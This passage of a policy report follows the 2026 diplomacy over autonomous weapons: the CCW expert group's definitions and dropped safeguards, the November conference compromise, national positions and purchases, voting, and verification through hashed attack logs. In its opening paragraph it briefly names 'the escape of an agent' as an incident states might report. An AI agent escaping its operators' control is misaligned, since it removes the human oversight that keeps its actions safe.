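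A channel is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Callers on an AI channel would also have to admit something embarrassing, such as the escape of an agent or a fault in a military program. Triolo thinks such a channel will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they share. Companies' accidents may therefore be easier to report than armies' mistakes, although armies' mistakes are more likely to look like an attack.

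Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. As of early December, neither government had published a definition of an incident.

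## The Geneva talks on a treaty for autonomous weapons

The understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent described covers two countries and defines none of its terms. Diplomats in Geneva have spent thirteen years discussing what human control over weapons should mean for every country, and many of them want to make such control binding law. In September 2026 they agreed on a detailed text about autonomous weapons, but in November they could not agree to turn it into a treaty.

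### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, so it can leave out one that would affect its own arsenal. The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Ukraine, but not Iran or North Korea.

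The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision that the other 127 support. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule to block progress. But the rule also keeps the large military powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them. Singapore's delegate defended this trade-off in September, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to build and use these weapons. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting that prepared for November's conference.

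### Why states gave up blinding lasers

In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them widely. A Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale that year, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. The United States had resisted a ban, but it changed its policy that year and cancelled the rifle laser.

Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. The weapon did hardly anything in battle that a rifle could not, and because it was small and likely to become cheap, any opponent could have used it on the soldiers and pilots of the states that developed it. Permanent blindness also horrified the public. The protocol's narrow definition made the ban easier to accept, since it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, and could still use lasers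 against cameras.

Autonomous weapons meet few of these conditions. Ukrainian and Russian experience suggests that software that can finish an attack when a drone's signal is jammed is very useful, and Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone already. The technology is also harder to separate from things armies want to keep, because the software that detects a target for a pilot can detect one for the drone itself. Autonomous drones also kill people in the same way as piloted ones. The objection is to how the decision was made, which is harder to show in a photograph than a blinded soldier.

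As with laser weapons, there is a fear that autonomous weapons will spread. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people. A ban on those weapons alone would come closest to the laser precedent, since it would leave armies free to use autonomy against missiles, drones and tanks. Armies would still give up more than they did under the laser ban, because both armies in Ukraine use drones against individual soldiers on a large scale.

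### From the first meetings to a draft text

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met regularly since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use.

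Progress then stopped. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, several delegations, particularly India and Cuba, objected to most of the draft report in 2021, so the Belgian chair could only issue it as his own summary. That year's review conference therefore had little to build on.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more concrete task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last four words let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there would be one. The new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

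Much of the argument was about single words. An earlier draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention, while the group's December *Rolling text* (2025) has "identify, select, and engage". The extra verb narrows the category, because a weapon now has to do all three. A drone that chooses among objects a person has already identified might fall outside it.

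The group had ten days of formal meetings a year, or thirty over its three-year mandate. Ukrainian developers can retrain a drone's software many times between sessions.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus on the last evening of its mandate. Earlier that day, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch had read out how delegations should understand the definition, which depends on what a weapon can do. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, the approach taken in the laser protocol. A purpose test would have been easy to evade, since a manufacturer could describe almost any drone as a reconnaissance aircraft.

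The chair also explained that officers have chosen the target themselves if they send a weapon against a particular formation they have identified. A weapon sent against a class of objects, such as any tank in an area, meets the definition because the weapon selects which ones to attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction.

The agreed elements require human judgment and control in using these weapons, so that attacks comply with the laws of war, and hold people responsible for attacks. They also list some measures for exercising that judgment and control. States are to review whether new weapons are lawful, reduce bias in the software and make sure that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

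The report's prohibitions add little new law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said the report mostly restates existing rules. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text refers to obligations a state already has. France praised the report for separating prohibited weapons from regulated ones, while Cuba complained that the group had removed prohibitions. Both are partly right, because the report keeps the two-part structure that treaty supporters wanted but puts hardly anything new in the prohibited part.

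The July draft was much stronger than the final report. It would have prohibited using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, as ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes. Brazil and the ICRC both regretted that the final report left this out. The report also dropped requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable, and that they undergo legal review after a modification. Norway regretted the absence of a rule that a person must authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute.

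The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, records in den Bosch's explanation of one of the cuts. Some delegations refused to accept "shall" in a paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have implied that existing duties were optional, so he removed the paragraph. According to Austria, it had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

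The July draft had already lost a limit that the ICRC considers necessary, restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. If schoolchildren have since replaced the soldiers, the bus still matches the weapon's target description, and the weapon could kill them. The draft also lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wanted partly because it doubts that software can recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering.

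The most important omission for weapons that depend on software is review after modification. The American delegate said the group needed more time to settle when and how states should review changes. The Pentagon's directive already requires a new review after substantial changes, so American policy is stricter on this point than the text the United States was willing to accept.

### The November conference

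Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the review conference open formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Human rights groups wanted the parties to finish negotiating within a year. Brazil and Ireland had said in September that merely extending the experts' mandate would be unacceptable. The ICRC's delegate made the same point, calling the mandate concluded and discharged.

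Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, cites a *Guardian* report that Russia also drew out the talks. The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into the early hours of Saturday, when it ended with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they will recommend what legal form it should take. A binding protocol is one possibility, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

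Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", and the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The compromise is slightly more than an extension, because the experts must now develop an instrument, whereas before they only had to list what one might contain. But the decision on whether it will be legally binding also needs consensus, so the same three governments can refuse again in 2028.

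### What governments said and what they buy

| State | Position in 2026 | What it is buying |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed immediate treaty negotiations; wanted several more years of expert work | A $54.6 billion request for its autonomous warfare office, of which Congress had granted none of the increase |
| Russia | Opposed new restrictions | Drones with terminal guidance, and the V2U, which may choose its own targets |
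| China | Supported developing rules, by consensus | AI-related contracts with a listed value of $535.5 million in 2023 and 2024 |
| India | Wanted more deliberation and no rival forum | Counter-drone systems and loitering munitions, within emergency contracts worth about $230 million |
| Israel | Opposed immediate treaty negotiations; ready to keep talking | Targeting software, and loitering munitions that it also exports |
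| Ukraine | Supported a protocol or was open to one | Drones with terminal guidance |

The American delegate argued that the group had made progress because it worked on details, and that an instrument would need more of that work, perhaps in separate legal and technical subgroups. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had questioned the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in an earlier session because it was new and not a requirement of the laws of war. The objection describes the law correctly, but treaty supporters would answer that a treaty is meant to create requirements. The American position also fits the Pentagon's interests, since the Pentagon is rewriting its own directive and would not want a treaty to fix rules it intends to change.

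Russia told the September meeting that existing law is sufficient, that each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. Precise weapons can spare civilians, but the evidence from Ukraine gives Russia's argument little support. CSIS found that Russia had kept using what was probably a fully autonomous system despite civilian casualties.

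China's proposal sounds close to what the treaty's supporters want, but it would restrict little. In a 2022 working paper China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons. It counted a weapon as unacceptable only if it was lethal, operated without any human intervention, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and changed its own behaviour by learning. Hardly any army would buy such a weapon, and the ban would not affect the PLA's systems for directing groups of aircraft or its homing torpedoes. In September 2026 China welcomed the experts' report and asked only for a mandate acceptable to all. It did not need to object to a treaty itself, because the United States and Russia were certain to do so.

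India said that states face different security conditions, and it does not want rules to stigmatise new technology or impede research. It also opposes a second forum, where it would lose its veto. With Pakistan and China arming, India is unlikely to accept a limit before they do. Israel gave few reasons in September. Its best-known military AI systems, Gospel and Lavender, fall outside the talks because they propose targets to officers and are not weapons.

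Ukraine's support for a protocol is surprising because the country is at war and depends on drones. LB.ua does not give Ukraine's reasons. Ukrainian drones mostly attack targets that a pilot has picked, so the treaty now under discussion might not cover many of them, although its capability test could cover a module that can also find targets by itself. Supporting a protocol also aligns Kyiv with many of its European partners, and Kyiv gives up nothing as long as Russia blocks it.

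A state's wealth and weapons do not reliably predict whether it supports a treaty. Germany, which is buying strike drones, called the September text excellent and wanted work on an instrument to go further. Turkey, which exports drones, said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Most of the treaty's active supporters, such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, buy few of the weapons concerned and would give up little, but they also have the most to fear if only the large powers decide the rules.

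### Votes in New York and voluntary declarations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and the treaty's supporters win easily there. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. A second passed in 2024 by 166 to 3, and a third in 2025 by 164 to 6. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The draft of the third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), had 21 sponsors when it first circulated, none of them among the six states in the table. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

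These resolutions are not binding, so they are easy to support. They are good evidence that most governments want rules, but weak evidence that they would accept limits on their own armies.

Governments have also tried to agree on voluntary principles at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use in The Hague in 2023. A similar number supported a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Ukraine, Germany and South Korea signed, but the United States and China declined. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and recommended testing, training and clear chains of command.

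The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared handicapping themselves against their adversaries. If he is right, voluntary declarations cannot help. If governments are instead in an assurance game, declarations show who intends to be careful, and the refusals of 2026 were discouraging but useful information.

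### Ways round the veto

Supporters do not have to wait for consensus in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the Convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, the secretary-general must convene a conference open to all states. By the coalition's count, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty in November, so they could probably reach the threshold. Panama suggested exploring this route in September. However, a majority may only be enough to call the conference. Under Article 8, the conference adopts protocols in the same way as states adopted the Convention, which they did without a vote, so opponents could attend and claim a veto again.

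A treaty outside the Convention would avoid that. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada and other states negotiated a separate ban the next year, and a group led by Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The mine ban still reduced production and trade well beyond its members, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it, citing the danger from Russia.

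Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether to move the talks elsewhere. South Africa warned that doing so would deepen divisions, while Austria argued that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. A treaty without the main producers would not bind them at first, but it could still affect them if it deterred investors, closed export markets or led allies to refuse to host the weapons.

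### Whether anyone could check

Even if states agreed on a treaty, a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one after an inspector had left. Missing radio parts can suggest that a drone is autonomous, as they did with the V2U, but a drone with a radio may also be able to choose its own targets.

The experts' definition makes inspection even harder. Because it depends on what a weapon is capable of, an inspector would have to establish everything the software could do, probably by reading the code or testing it at length. Turkey stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, and few armies that depend on secret software would disagree.

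Supporters of a treaty can reply that most of the laws of war work without inspectors. The blinding-laser protocol has none, and states have largely kept to it. Armies follow such rules because they train their soldiers in them, have lawyers review new weapons and fear punishment or disgrace if violations come to light. This is good evidence that an unverifiable treaty can be useful, but weaker evidence that states would obey one on autonomous weapons. An army would gain little by cheating on the laser ban, whereas a hidden autonomous mode could be what gets its drones through jamming.

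Treaty supporters can also push to regulate how the weapons are used more than how they are built. Rules could limit where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, and what it may attack. Investigators could then check evidence from wreckage, video and victims against those limits. A ban on autonomous targeting of people would be easier to investigate than a ban on autonomy itself, but investigators would still have to show that no operator had chosen the victim.

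Records could supply that proof. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies log every attack, including the operator's decision, and run each log through a mathematical function that turns it into a short code. The army would give the codes to an international body and keep the logs secret. If someone later disputed an attack, investigators would ask for that log and compute its code again. Changing even one character of the log produces a different code, so investigators could tell if the army had altered it. They would not need to see the weapon's software.

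The method proves that a log has not changed since the army deposited its code, but not that the log was accurate. An army could record a command that nobody gave, or fly some drones without logs. The method suits terminal guidance fairly well, because the pilot locks on while the radio link still works and the control station can record the choice. A drone that selects targets after losing contact usually destroys the evidence of its choice when it explodes.

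The United States and India suggested a more modest step in September, asking governments to exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. This would show which armies had written procedures, though it would not detect cheating. The group dropped traceability from the text the same month, so a duty to keep records would first have to be restored. Norway and other supporters said then that they wanted the omitted safeguards back in the next round, which begins in 2027.
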